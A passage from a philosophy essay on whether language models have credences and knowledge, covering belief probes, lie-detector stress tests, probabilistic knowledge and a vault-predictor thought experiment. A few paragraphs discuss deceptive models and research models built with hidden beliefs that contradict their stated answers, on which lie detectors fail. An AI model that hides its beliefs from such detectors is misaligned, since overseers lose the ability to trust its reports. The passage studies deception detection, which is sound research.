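Probes avoid this problem because they don't rely on the model's answers, but they can pick up something other than belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state should meet, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the values we read from the state are accurate for claims about which the model should know the truth. If they are credences, we measure this with a strictly proper scoring rule.
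- *Coherence*: the values roughly obey the laws of probability, extend to compound claims, and don't depend on wording. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same value as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the state works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on the state to produce its output. Suppose a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas keep people dry" toward false, it should become less likely to recommend the umbrella.

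Neither accuracy nor coherence alone is enough to identify a model's degrees of confidence. On well-settled claims, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being true and easy to verify online, and whatever is true in a consistent novel is also coherent. There is some evidence against uniformity, since Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction in a model's activations that separates true sentences from false ones can differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities. Use is hard to test because we rarely know what a model is trying to do. True beliefs would help a deceptive model as much as an honest one, but the two would produce different outputs.

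Herrmann and Levinstein admit that requiring reasonable beliefs may be more attractive philosophically than requiring accurate ones. Researchers control a model's training data, so they could give the model false beliefs that were reasonable given that data. Herrmann and Levinstein still prefer accuracy for the practical reasons we saw earlier, but they make a possible exception for models trained on artificial data, such as the small transformers for which Shai and colleagues could calculate the right probabilities exactly.

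This choice makes systematic errors harder to find. Suppose researchers train a probe on 1,000 settled claims, and the model has the same misconception about 50 of them. A flexible probe may learn to recognize those 50 and give the right answers, which hides the misconception. A simpler probe may correctly report what the model believes, but the researchers will count those 50 answers as the probe's mistakes.

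Herrmann and Levinstein treat accuracy as a starting point. They compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where we first assume that the speaker is right about simple matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room, before we consider their views on monetary policy. Once we have used settled claims to learn how to read the model's states, we can look for false beliefs elsewhere. This requires the model to represent belief uniformly across subjects, because otherwise a surprising value on a new subject may only mean that the probe has stopped working there. We can also check how the model uses the state. If its advice follows the false value, and changes when researchers alter the state, the error is probably the model's and not the probe's.

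Jacqueline Harding's similar list for linguistic properties includes the condition that a state must be able to misrepresent. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this condition redundant for beliefs, since a state that marks claims as true or false can mark one wrongly. Their argument is convincing for a yes/no mark, but for a confidence of 0.1 we still need to decide whether being wrong means being far from the truth, from the frequency or from the evidence.

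### Probes since the negation test

Early probes failed a simple test of coherence. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", none of which contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann (2025), in *Still no lie detector for language models*, added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, roughly the level of guessing, even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences. Anyone who trusted such a probe might have concluded that the model was wrong about penguins, when the error was in the probe. A second method, from Collin Burns and colleagues, looked for values that were consistent between a claim and its negation, but it also failed to generalize.

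In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained probes on roughly equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences. But newer tests have exposed other weaknesses. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested could not reliably identify the falsehoods, especially when comparing right and wrong answers from the same character. A probe that gives a high value to a conspiracy theory may be measuring the character's opinion rather than the model's, if the model has one.

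In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also built 13 models with hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and confirmed those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models, so probes became less reliable when a model's answers differed from its beliefs, which is when we would most want them. Only a detector that read the written reasoning still worked well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in that reasoning.

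### One number behind many answers

Even a perfect instrument can measure a model's degree of confidence only if the model has one. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number could explain a model's answers to many questions about the same case. They gave nine models 500 cases for each of three tasks: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, judging whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and predicting which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher average result.

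For each case, the models answered 16 separate prompts. They estimated the event's probability in three and made a decision in the other 13. Some decisions had a stated threshold, such as acting only if the probability was above 10 percent. Others involved a bet that won 9 points or lost 1, or a missed case that was nine times as bad as a false alarm. These descriptions all imply the same threshold, because at a probability of 10 percent, acting and not acting have the same expected value.

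Smolin and Wilder assumed that one hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers. For each decision they fitted the equation

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{act})}{1-P(\text{act})} = \alpha + \beta\,\ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta > 0$$

Together, α and β determine the value of *z* at which the model acts half the time, and β also determines how sharply its behavior changes around that value. If the model acts half the time when *z* is 0.1, and β is 2, then it acts 84 percent of the time when *z* is 0.2 and 18 percent when *z* is 0.05.

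They then estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When they fitted the equation on two areas and tested it on the third, the predictions were still accurate. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

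Weaker models were much less predictable, and their behavior depended on how the prompt described the decision. They often needed a higher probability before acting when the decision was presented as a bet. The strongest model in this comparison, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to using the thresholds in its instructions.

This is good evidence that capable models answer such questions as if they had one degree of confidence in each case. It is weaker evidence about how high that confidence is, because *z* gets its scale from the probabilities the model states. Suppose a model that should act above 0.1 acts only when its stated probability is above 0.2. When it states 0.2, its confidence may be 0.1 and overstated, or it may be 0.2 and the model may be reluctant to act. The same ambiguity arose with the vault's controller, which might have been overestimating either the probability of a theft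 or its cost.

A model's weights also don't determine a single degree of confidence for each case. In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case five separate times, and collected several stated probabilities after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case. If one run of a model arrives at 0.1 and another at 0.4 from the same notes, we can ask whether each run is wrong, but the model didn't have a single degree of confidence all along.

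### Probabilities that do not add up

A different test compares the probabilities that a model gives to related claims. Li and colleagues tested the commercial model Jev on 480 pairs, each consisting of a claim and its negation. The two probabilities in a pair should add up to 1. Jev's totals were off by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between repeated calls would explain. The error was largest when Jev was uncertain, averaging 0.142 when it gave the claim a probability between 0.3 and 0.7.

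For comparison, they tested the open model Qwen3.8-27B in two ways. When they used the probability of its first token, it missed by 0.293. When they asked it to write down its probabilities, it missed by only 0.122. The direction of the error changed too:

| Qwen3.8-27B | First token | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Average total for a claim and its negation | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 196 | 10 |
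| Pairs with "yes" to both | 4 | 47 |

The two methods can't both be correctly measuring one coherent set of degrees of confidence. Li and colleagues conclude that some of the incoherence comes from how the model's confidence is measured rather than from its underlying judgment. Some may also come from sensitivity to wording, which they did not test with paraphrases.

If a model gives 0.11 to a claim and 0.42 to its negation, then by Joyce's argument 0.345 and 0.655 would be more accurate whether or not the claim is true. So we know the numbers are faulty, but we don't know that the model's underlying state is. The model might have a credence of 0.3 in the claim, and both questions might distort it. Smolin and Wilder's equation allows for this, because it gives every decision its own α and β. A single graded state may therefore produce incoherent answers, but then we can't take any one answer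 as the state's value.

### True, false and neither

Most probes place every sentence somewhere between true and false. Dies and colleagues used probes with a third option, "neither", on 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The sentences were about where cities are, what medicines are used for and what words mean. The "neither" sentences contained invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

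The third option, "neither", helps distinguish denial from the absence of any view. Suppose a probe gives a true sentence 0.1 for "true" and 0.9 for "false", and gives another sentence 0.1 for "true", 0.1 for "false" and 0.8 for "neither". Both have a low probability of being true, but only the first looks like a denial. However, a probe that learned "neither" from invented names may be detecting unfamiliar words. It might miss suspended judgment about something familiar, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even.

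Dies and colleagues also measured how well a belief holds up alongside the model's other beliefs. A model might support "Oslo is in Norway" as strongly as "Paris is in France" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which would make its belief about Oslo more fragile. They define the stability of a belief *b* as

$$\gamma(b) = \frac{\text{number of claims } x \text{ for which } P(b \mid x) > t}{\text{number of claims } x}$$

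Here *x* ranges over every other claim that the model does not disbelieve, and *t* is the lowest probability of "true" among the model's beliefs. A probe applied to sentences of the form "Given *x*, *b*" provided the estimates of $P(b \mid x)$.

The probability of a belief accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. To test whether the remaining variation mattered, the researchers paired beliefs with similar probabilities and had the models defend them against three challenges from a disagreeing user. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the models' confidence in the less stable beliefs changed more on average. But the effects were small, and the result was statistically clear in only 11 combinations, with one clear result in the opposite direction.

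If stability is a real property of these models, one number per claim does not fully describe their confidence, and a standard of error for the probability would not measure whether a model changes its probability too quickly or too slowly. The earlier example of two predictors was similar. Both gave a theft a probability of 0.1, one after 10 flickers and the other after 1,000.

The numbers depend heavily on the method. When Dies and colleagues estimated $P(b \mid x)$ in another way, the stability scores moved close to 1, although the two methods' rankings of beliefs were still positively correlated. The probabilities for *b*, *x* and "Given *x*, *b*" almost never fit together exactly, but the typical adjustment needed to make them fit was small, from 0.015 for cities to 0.062 for word definitions. Dies and colleagues warn that their values estimate how strongly a model's representations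 support a claim, and do not directly measure a unique hidden degree of confidence.

### Whether these states are credences

The disagreement about whether language models have credences is partly about what a credence is. Keeling and Street distinguish two views. Mentalists think credences are real states that help to cause behavior. Behaviorists, including many economists, think they are numbers that we derive from someone's choices. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models mean credences in the mentalist sense, because these researchers hope to learn about the models' processing and to train models to report it honestly.

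Smolin and Wilder's results come close to establishing that models have credences in the behaviorist sense, at least in capable models facing simple decisions. They don't establish credences in the mentalist sense, because Smolin and Wilder didn't look inside the models, and they grant that a skeptic could accept all their findings and still deny that the models believe anything. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) defend a position in between. They had four small models choose between options such as two drugs that differed in safety, efficacy and two other attributes. A simple equation fitted to earlier choices correctly predicted 80 percent of new ones, but the attribute that a model named as most important matched the equation's only 61 percent of the time. The models behaved as if they had stable priorities but could only partly describe them.

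Other evidence bears more directly on internal states. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main theories' conditions for representation. One of their examples is a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes could read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7 percent, and altering those activations changed the moves it predicted. They also describe the belief states that Shai and colleagues found as, in effect, a transformer's credences about the hidden state of its source. But they hold that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for such dispositions suggestive but inconclusive.

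Hofweber and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even if a model represents the world. A false belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that one is a chef when one is not. In a model that has only been pretrained, the function of every internal state is to help predict text. A false but simple picture of the world that predicted the text well would not be defective, so they conclude that it would not be a belief. Further training that rewards truthful answers could make truth the standard for these states, although Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters reward answers the raters believe to be true.

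Hofweber and colleagues argue that an internal state of a pretrained model would not be defective merely because it was inaccurate. They can accept Herrmann and Levinstein's point that tracking the truth may help such a model predict text. On their view, a pretrained predictor that gave "swapped" 0.1 on the night of a theft might not be defective, as long as it predicted the footage well. Its internal state could still misrepresent the diamond, since a state can have false content and still serve its function.

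## Whether a low but calibrated confidence in a truth can count as knowledge

A predictor that gives "swapped" a probability of 0.1 on the night of a theft may be working exactly as it should, but it would be strange to say that it knows about the theft. The simplest argument that it doesn't know has three premises:

1. Knowing that something is so requires believing it.
2. Believing something requires having a high credence in it.
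3. On the night of the theft, the predictor's credence in "swapped" is 0.1.

The predictor therefore does not know that thieves swapped the diamond. The third premise assumes that state *r* is a credence, which is disputed, but we can grant it here.

The predictor's lack of knowledge doesn't settle whether it misrepresents the diamond. Suppose someone rolls a fair die under a cup and it lands on six. A person who gives six a credence of 1/6 doesn't know how the die landed but isn't mistaken. A person who is certain that it landed on two doesn't know either, and is also mistaken. The three standards of error give different results for the predictor's credence of 0.1, but we can apply each of them without first deciding what the predictor knows.

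### Knowledge without confidence

In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford challenged the first premise with a story about a man who insists he has never learned any English history. A friend quizzes him anyway, and he gets several dates right, including the year Elizabeth I died, although he thinks he is only guessing. He learned the dates at school but has forgotten doing so. Radford argued that the man knows the dates even though he doesn't believe his own answers.

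In 2013, Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel surveyed people about a similar case. A student who has studied hard panics near the end of an exam and writes down the right date, feeling that it is a guess. A large majority said that she knew the date, but only a minority said that she believed it. Critics replied that "believe" has a thin sense, in which people believe whatever they represent as true and store as information, and a thicker sense, in which they must also endorse it in some way. The student could believe the date in only the thin sense, so knowledge might still require belief.

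Whoever is right, the student's case differs from the predictor's. Her memory contains the right date, and if she had learned a different date, she would have written that one. The predictor has nothing that corresponds to her memory, because state *r* is the same on the ten nights with a swap and the ninety without. The cases would be more alike if one of the network's inner layers entered a special state on exactly the ten nights with a swap, but the later layers did not use it and the output stayed at 0.1. We might then say that the predictor knew about the theft but had no confidence in it.

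### How much confidence belief requires

The second premise is also open to doubt. John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argue in *Belief is weak* (2016) that believing something, in the everyday sense, requires only thinking it likely. Part of their case is that "It's raining, but I'm not sure it's raining" sounds wrong, while "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure" sounds fine. They also point out that "I don't think she's coming" usually means "I think she's not coming". "Want" works the same way but "need" does not, and they hold that only verbs for weak states of mind allow this shift.

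Clarke (2022), in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, replies that speakers often use "I believe" to soften a claim rather than to report a belief. A sentence can be acceptable for what it suggests even if it is literally false. Asked whether Senator Simon Cameron would steal, the congressman Thaddeus Stevens supposedly told Lincoln that Cameron "would not steal a red-hot stove". This would have been a good answer even if Cameron would have stolen the stove. Likewise, "I believe it's raining" may be acceptable because it suggests that the speaker has only limited support for the claim that it's raining, whether or not the speaker believes it. Clarke adds that English has other everyday expressions for belief that fail the linguistic tests for weakness.

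Weak belief would not help the predictor in the vault, because the predictor gives "not swapped" a probability of 0.9. But Clarke also describes weak belief as thinking something more likely than the salient alternatives, which is possible even with a very low credence. Suppose the owner already knows about the theft and wants to know which of 19 guards did it. The predictor gives 0.1 to the guilty guard and 0.05 to each of the other 18. In this weak sense it believes that the guilty guard did it, although it assigns nine times as much probability to someone else having done it.

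A high credence doesn't guarantee knowledge either. Suppose you hold a lottery ticket with one chance in a hundred of winning. You are 0.99 confident that it will lose, and it does. Many people would say you didn't know it would lose. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre find it reasonable to believe that the ticket will lose but improper to assert it. Clarke thinks there are conflicting intuitions even about believing it, since the ticket is almost, but not quite, certain to lose.

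The lottery suggests that low confidence is not the main reason the predictor doesn't know about the theft. On the ninety nights with a harmless flicker, it gives 0.9 to "not swapped", which is true. But it still doesn't know that the diamond is safe, because it would have given the same 0.9 if there had been a theft. Higher confidence would not help. Someone who has no camera and knows only how rare thefts are can be 0.99 confident on each of the 1,000 nights that the diamond is safe, and still not know that it is safe tonight. Both lack evidence that would have been different if the diamond had been swapped.

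### Credences that are themselves knowledge

Even if the predictor doesn't know that thieves swapped the diamond, it might know that a swap is 0.1 likely. In *Probabilistic Knowledge*, Moss (2018) argues that credences can be knowledge in the same way that full beliefs can. A person with a credence of 0.4 that it is raining may know that rain is 0.4 likely.

*On Probabilistic Knowledge* (MacFarlane 2019) explains why Moss's claim is more radical than the unremarkable claim that people can know facts about frequencies or chances. For Moss, believing that snow is likely is simply having a high credence in snow. It is not a belief about the objective chance of snow, the frequency of snow on similar days, or how strongly some body of evidence supports snow. This separates Moss's view from Buchanan and Dogramaci's, on which a credence is a belief about evidential probability. Like Yalcin, Moss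 represents the content of the belief that snow is likely as a set of probability assignments.

Konek, in *Probabilistic Knowledge and Cognitive Ability*, gives several reasons to think that a credence can be knowledge. In Konek's version of the Amy's package story, she phones the post office and a reliable receptionist says that the package has probably arrived. It is natural to say that Amy now knows this. But she doesn't fully believe that the package has arrived, and she can't have learned that the chance it has arrived is high but less than 1, because she knows that the chance of a past event is either 0 or 1. The best candidate for her new knowledge seems to be her high credence. Konek makes the same point about climate scientists, who often report that some outcome is very likely or more likely than not. Their research seems to produce knowledge even when it doesn't justify a full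 belief about what will happen.

Another reason is that credences can be right by luck, just as beliefs can. In an example that Konek adapts from Linda Zagzebski, Mary comes home, sees a man slouched in a chair, and whispers to her daughter that Daddy is probably sleeping. The man is her husband's brother, who she thought was abroad. Her husband is asleep in another chair in the room, where she can't see him. Mary's high credence that her husband is asleep fits her evidence and is close to the truth, but something is wrong with it. If credences can be knowledge, we can explain the problem by saying that hers isn't knowledge because it is accurate only by luck.

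Moss's view does not make it easier to know plain facts. According to Easwaran's (2018) review of Moss's book, *Probabilistic Knowledge*, a person strictly knows that Paris is the largest city in Europe only if their credences rule out London being larger. Moss treats ordinary claims to know such things as loose speech, like saying that a meeting starts at exactly three o'clock when it starts a few seconds later. A credence of 0.999 may be close enough to certainty for the purpose at hand, but 0.1 never is, so Moss would agree that the predictor doesn't know there was a swap.

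### When the swap really happened

Knowledge is factive, meaning nobody can know something false. If the predictor knows that a swap has a probability of 0.1, then its probability must really be 0.1. But on that night the diamond has already been swapped for a fake. Easwaran calls this the biggest worry about probabilistic knowledge, and illustrates it with the claim that a restaurant is probably to the left. The restaurant is either to the left or to the right, so it is unclear how "probably to the left" could be true.

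Moss discusses an argument, which MacFarlane reports, that turns this worry into a proof that nobody can have such knowledge. Someone has tossed a fair coin, and you haven't seen the result. You think heads is 0.5 likely. But the coin landed either heads or tails. If it landed tails, heads is not 0.5 likely, because it didn't happen. If it landed heads, heads is not 0.5 likely either. So either way, heads is not 0.5 likely, and you can't know that it is.

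Moss replies that the argument rests on a confusion. You are certain that the coin landed either heads or tails, but the argument requires you to be either certain of heads or certain of tails, and you aren't. MacFarlane accepts this reply but thinks a difficulty remains. When you look at the coin, you will learn how it landed, and so you will know that heads is not 0.5 likely. If knowledge is factive, you can't consistently say both that you know now that heads is 0.5 likely and that you will soon know that it isn't.

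Moss's view gives much the same result in the vault case as Buchanan and Dogramaci's. An owner who has seen only the flicker can say that the predictor knows that a swap is 0.1 likely, but has to withdraw this after examining the stone, whether it is fake or genuine. This is because Moss holds that a probabilistic content is false if it is inconsistent with a true one, even if the believer had good reason to accept it. "A swap is 0.1 likely" is inconsistent with both "there was a swap" and "there was no swap".

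MacFarlane himself holds that the truth of such contents depends on what the person assessing them knows. The predictor's 0.1 can then be true relative to what the owner knew at midnight and false relative to what the owner knows in the morning, and neither assessment is a mistake. Moss rejects this kind of relative truth and says instead that the earlier belief was justified but false. MacFarlane doubts that this works, since a justified belief is normally one formed in a way likely to lead to the truth. By the owner's standards in the morning, the predictor's 0.1 was false on every night with a flicker, so it is hard to see how the method that produced it was likely to lead to the truth.

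On all hundred nights, the predictor could know the ordinary fact that one flicker in ten coincides with a theft. Examining the stone wouldn't show this to be false. If *r* has a frequency as its content, as on one version of the content reading, it could amount to knowledge of this fact. But someone could know this fact without knowing whether tonight's stone is real. Moss's proposal is interesting because it would allow for knowledge about tonight, but a later discovery about tonight takes that knowledge away.

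Purely statistical evidence may not be enough for knowledge. In an example that MacFarlane takes from Moss, the organizers of a rodeo know that 60 percent of the audience climbed the fence to avoid paying. They are justified in having a credence of 0.6 that Elwood, a random member of the audience, climbed the fence. But Moss holds that they don't *know* that he is 0.6 likely to have done so, because they can't rule out that he is an exception to the statistics about the crowd. That would explain why they can't sue him.

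Predictor A, which gives 0.1 on every night with a flicker, also relies on statistics about a group. Easwaran explains that Moss doesn't reject all such knowledge. We can know that a bird is yellow from the sound it makes because 90 percent of the birds that make that sound are yellow. Judgments about people are different because legal or moral norms require us to consider that an individual may not be like the rest of the group. No such norm applies to nights in a vault, so A's 0.1 may count as knowledge, as the judgment about the bird does. If the owner used a similar statistic to accuse a particular guard, the case would be more like Elwood's.

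The owner may still have reason to take exceptions seriously. Predictor B, which has a microphone, gives a swap a probability of 0.5 on noisy nights and 0 on silent ones. Anyone who has the microphone's information will therefore deny that A knows that a swap is 0.1 likely. B may have ordinary knowledge on the silent nights. If it is a law of this vault that thieves always make noise, silence guarantees that the diamond is safe, and B is certain that it is.

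### Skill and lucky calibration

Many philosophers think that knowledge also has to be safe, meaning that the believer could not easily have been wrong. This is hard to apply to credences. Suppose your ticket probably lost. It could easily have won, and then "it probably lost" would have been false. Moss replies that whether the belief is safe depends on how we describe the other possibility. "It probably lost" is false if we describe that possibility as one in which your ticket won, but it can still be true if we describe it as one in which the machine drew the numbers a moment later. MacFarlane thinks this concedes too much, since merely drawing attention to the chance of winning shouldn't take away someone's knowledge that the ticket probably lost. He suggests looking for a different way to exclude luck.

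Konek uses accuracy instead of truth. On this account, credences count as knowledge only if they could not easily have been wildly inaccurate and their accuracy is due to the believer's ability. These conditions usually go together, but one can hold without the other. For example, a forecaster might be unable to read polls but have a rich admirer who secretly pays voters to make the forecasts come true. The forecasts could not easily have been wildly inaccurate, but their accuracy has nothing to do with the forecaster's skill.

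For Konek, skill consists in reasoning so that one's evidence, rather than hunches or other accidents, explains as far as possible how accurate one's credences are. He does not define it as a tendency to reach accurate credences. A good doctor who can only talk to a patient through a locked door will spread her credence over several illnesses, most of which the patient doesn't have. Her credences will be rather inaccurate, but any skilled doctor in her position would have much the same ones.

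For example, two doctors with the same information see a patient with chest pain. Jim has a strong hunch that the cause is hyperventilation, while Betsy gives similar credences to several causes. After seeing the same test results, both are confident, correctly, that it is hyperventilation. Jim is slightly more accurate than Betsy, but mostly because he began with a lucky hunch and the tests hardly changed his mind. Konek compares skill to the guidance system of a Mars rover whose sensors don't work until it drops its heat shield. A skillful rover has about the same chance of landing near its target wherever it is when they start working.

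This gives a way to tell knowledge from lucky calibration. Suppose two predictors learn from the same 100 flickers, 10 of which coincide with a theft. Each begins with a guess about the rate of theft. One treats its guess as if it came from 10 earlier flickers, and the other treats its guess as if it came from 1,000. The table shows the probability each would give after the 100 flickers, depending on its initial guess.

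| Weight of the initial guess | Initial guess of 0.1 | Initial guess of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 flickers | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 flickers | 0.10 | 0.37 |

If both predictors began with a guess of 0.1, both now give 0.1 and are perfectly calibrated on these nights. But if they had begun with 0.4, the second would now give 0.37, while the first would still be close to 0.1. The second predictor's calibration therefore depends on a lucky start. Engineers could test a real network for this dependence by training it several times from different starting weights.

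The test concerns how the predictor arrived at 0.1, and doesn't show that 0.1 is knowledge on the night of a theft. On that night the Brier penalty is 0.81, which plausibly counts as wildly inaccurate, though Konek leaves open what would fix the threshold. On the other ninety nights the penalty is only 0.01, but a theft could easily have happened, and the penalty would then have been 0.81. So if 0.81 is too much, the predictor's 0.1 is not knowledge on any night with a flicker, however skillfully it reached that number. A credence of 0.5 in a coin toss and B's 0.5 on noisy nights do better by this condition, because the penalty is 0.25 whatever happens.

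The ability condition, like Tang's condition about fuller grounds, counts against a version of A that registers the noise but ignores it, because that version's evidence explains less of its accuracy than it could.

### Knowledge as ranking

Researchers who want to measure what a language model knows need a definition that they can compute. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, propose one that doesn't depend on how high the model's confidence is. A model knows a fact to the extent that it ranks right answers above wrong ones:

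$$K = \frac{\text{number of (right, wrong) pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{number of (right, wrong) pairs}}$$

If $K = 1$, the model ranks every right answer above every plausible wrong one, which Gekhman and colleagues count as perfect knowledge. In principle one should average $K$ over different wordings of the question, but their experiment used only one wording per question. The ranking can use the model's output probabilities or its internal activations, and if the activations give a higher $K$, the model has what they call hidden knowledge.

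The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label a musician records for and who wrote a book. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right answer if the model had not produced it. Another language model judged which answers were right. The researchers scored each answer by the probability that the model would write it, by that probability adjusted for length, and by the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. For the internal score, they trained a linear probe on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones.

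The probe gave a higher *K* than any of the output scores in all 12 combinations of model and type of question. The difference averaged 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. On 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote that answer in 1,000 attempts.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The candidates included two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. These are Gemma's scores:

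| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

By the probe's scores, Gemma counts as knowing the answer perfectly because every wrong answer scores lower than "Volvo", even though "Volvo" scores only 0.08. Gekhman and colleagues compare such cases to a word on the tip of one's tongue. The cases also resemble that of the student who writes the right date but thinks she is guessing.

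A confidence of 0.1 in the truth can therefore count as perfect knowledge or as none. If the predictor gives the guilty guard 0.1 and each of the other 18 guards 0.05, it ranks the right answer above all 18 wrong ones, so $K = 1$. On the night of a swap, the predictor also gives "swapped" 0.1, but it ranks the only wrong answer, "not swapped", higher at 0.9, so $K = 0$.

This difference depends partly on how we list the answers. If we divided "not swapped" into 18 detailed descriptions of a harmless night, each with a probability of 0.05, "swapped" would rank first and *K* would be 1. Gekhman and colleagues limit this freedom by requiring the wrong answers to be of the same type as the right one, such as other companies. With only "swapped" and "not swapped" on the list, the measure also implies that on the ninety harmless nights the predictor knows perfectly that the diamond is safe, because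 0.9 is more than 0.1. This is odd, since the lottery example suggested that this is not knowledge.

The case of the guards has a further problem if the probabilities are calibrated. Suppose there are 100 similar thefts, and each time the predictor gives one guard a calibrated probability of 0.1 and the others 0.05. The top suspect is guilty in only ten cases. *K* is 1 in those ten and 0 in the other ninety, where the guilty guard ranks below the top suspect and ties with everyone else, so *K* averages 0.1. This is better than picking a guard at random, which would be right about five times in a hundred, but we would hardly say that the predictor knows who did it in the ten cases where its top suspect is guilty.

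If the top suspect were guilty in 95 of the 100 cases, it would be much more natural to say that the predictor knew. But then 0.1 would be far too low to be calibrated. The student's confidence is also too low, since her "guesses" about history are right much more often than it suggests. Low confidence can accompany knowledge when it understates how reliable the answer is, and calibration rules out such understatement. This seems to me the best reason to deny that a calibrated 0.1 is knowledge of a plain fact, since it doesn't depend on how much confidence the word "believe" requires.

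### Confidence that gives way

Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out related facts. A model that ranks Paris first as the capital of France might not know that Paris is in France. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Illusions of Confidence?* why this omission could matter even when a model's confidence is as high as possible. They collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading material to the prompt, its accuracy on them fell to 33.8 percent. For instance, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it changed its answer after other speakers in the prompt agreed on Jacob Palis.

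Xu and colleagues suggest that a robust belief fits into a network of related beliefs. Their measure multiplies how often the model answers the main question correctly by the geometric mean of how often it answers related questions correctly:

$$S = \hat p_0 \times \left(\hat p_1 \, \hat p_2 \cdots \hat p_m\right)^{1/m}$$

Here $\hat p_0$ is the frequency of right answers to the main question, and the other frequencies are for *m* related questions, such as questions about Viana's career. Suppose a model always answers the main question correctly and gets four related questions right with frequencies of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The product of these four frequencies is 0.1, and *S* is its fourth root, 0.56. A second model that also always answers the main question correctly, but has a frequency of 0.9 on each related question, would score 0.9. Repeating the main question would not distinguish the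 two models, because both always get it right.

They tested the measure on four models, using only questions that a model had always answered correctly. In one test, other speakers gave a wrong answer or discussed a wrong candidate. Accuracy fell less on the 35 percent of questions with the highest scores than on the 35 percent with the lowest:

| Model | Fall, highest scores | Fall, lowest scores |
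|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 16.0 points | 25.7 points |
| Qwen3 | 17.6 points | 28.8 points |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 11.3 points | 22.6 points |
| OLMo2 | 18.7 points | 28.3 points |

A model that changes its answer under pressure may still have known the right answer beforehand. The student in the exam might also change her date if several classmates confidently gave another, and a sensible person often defers to a group that disagrees. But some of the misleading material contained no false statements and did not answer the question. If the right answer was Newton, the material might be true statements about Leibniz. Switching to Leibniz because of these statements is not a reasonable response to evidence, and it suggests that something other than evidence strongly influenced the model's confidence.

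The same kind of test could apply to low confidence. If true but irrelevant remarks about burglaries in another city raised the predictor's confidence from 0.1 to 0.6, its 0.1 would be hard to credit to skill in Konek's sense, even if the predictor had been calibrated on every night without such remarks.

### What philosophers say knowledge requires

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked 105 people how much they agreed with five definitions of knowledge. About half of the respondents were philosophers, and just over a third were computer scientists.

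| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| True belief with a justification | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that comes from intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that helps one make correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |
| A basic state that we cannot define by belief or justification | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |

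Under the definition of knowledge most popular among philosophers, a belief counts as knowledge only if it is true because of an intellectual virtue, meaning a trait that aims at the truth, and not by accident. This is close to Konek's ability condition. Fierro and colleagues say that testing for this in a language model is an open problem, though it might help to find out whether a model is recalling a fact or guessing.

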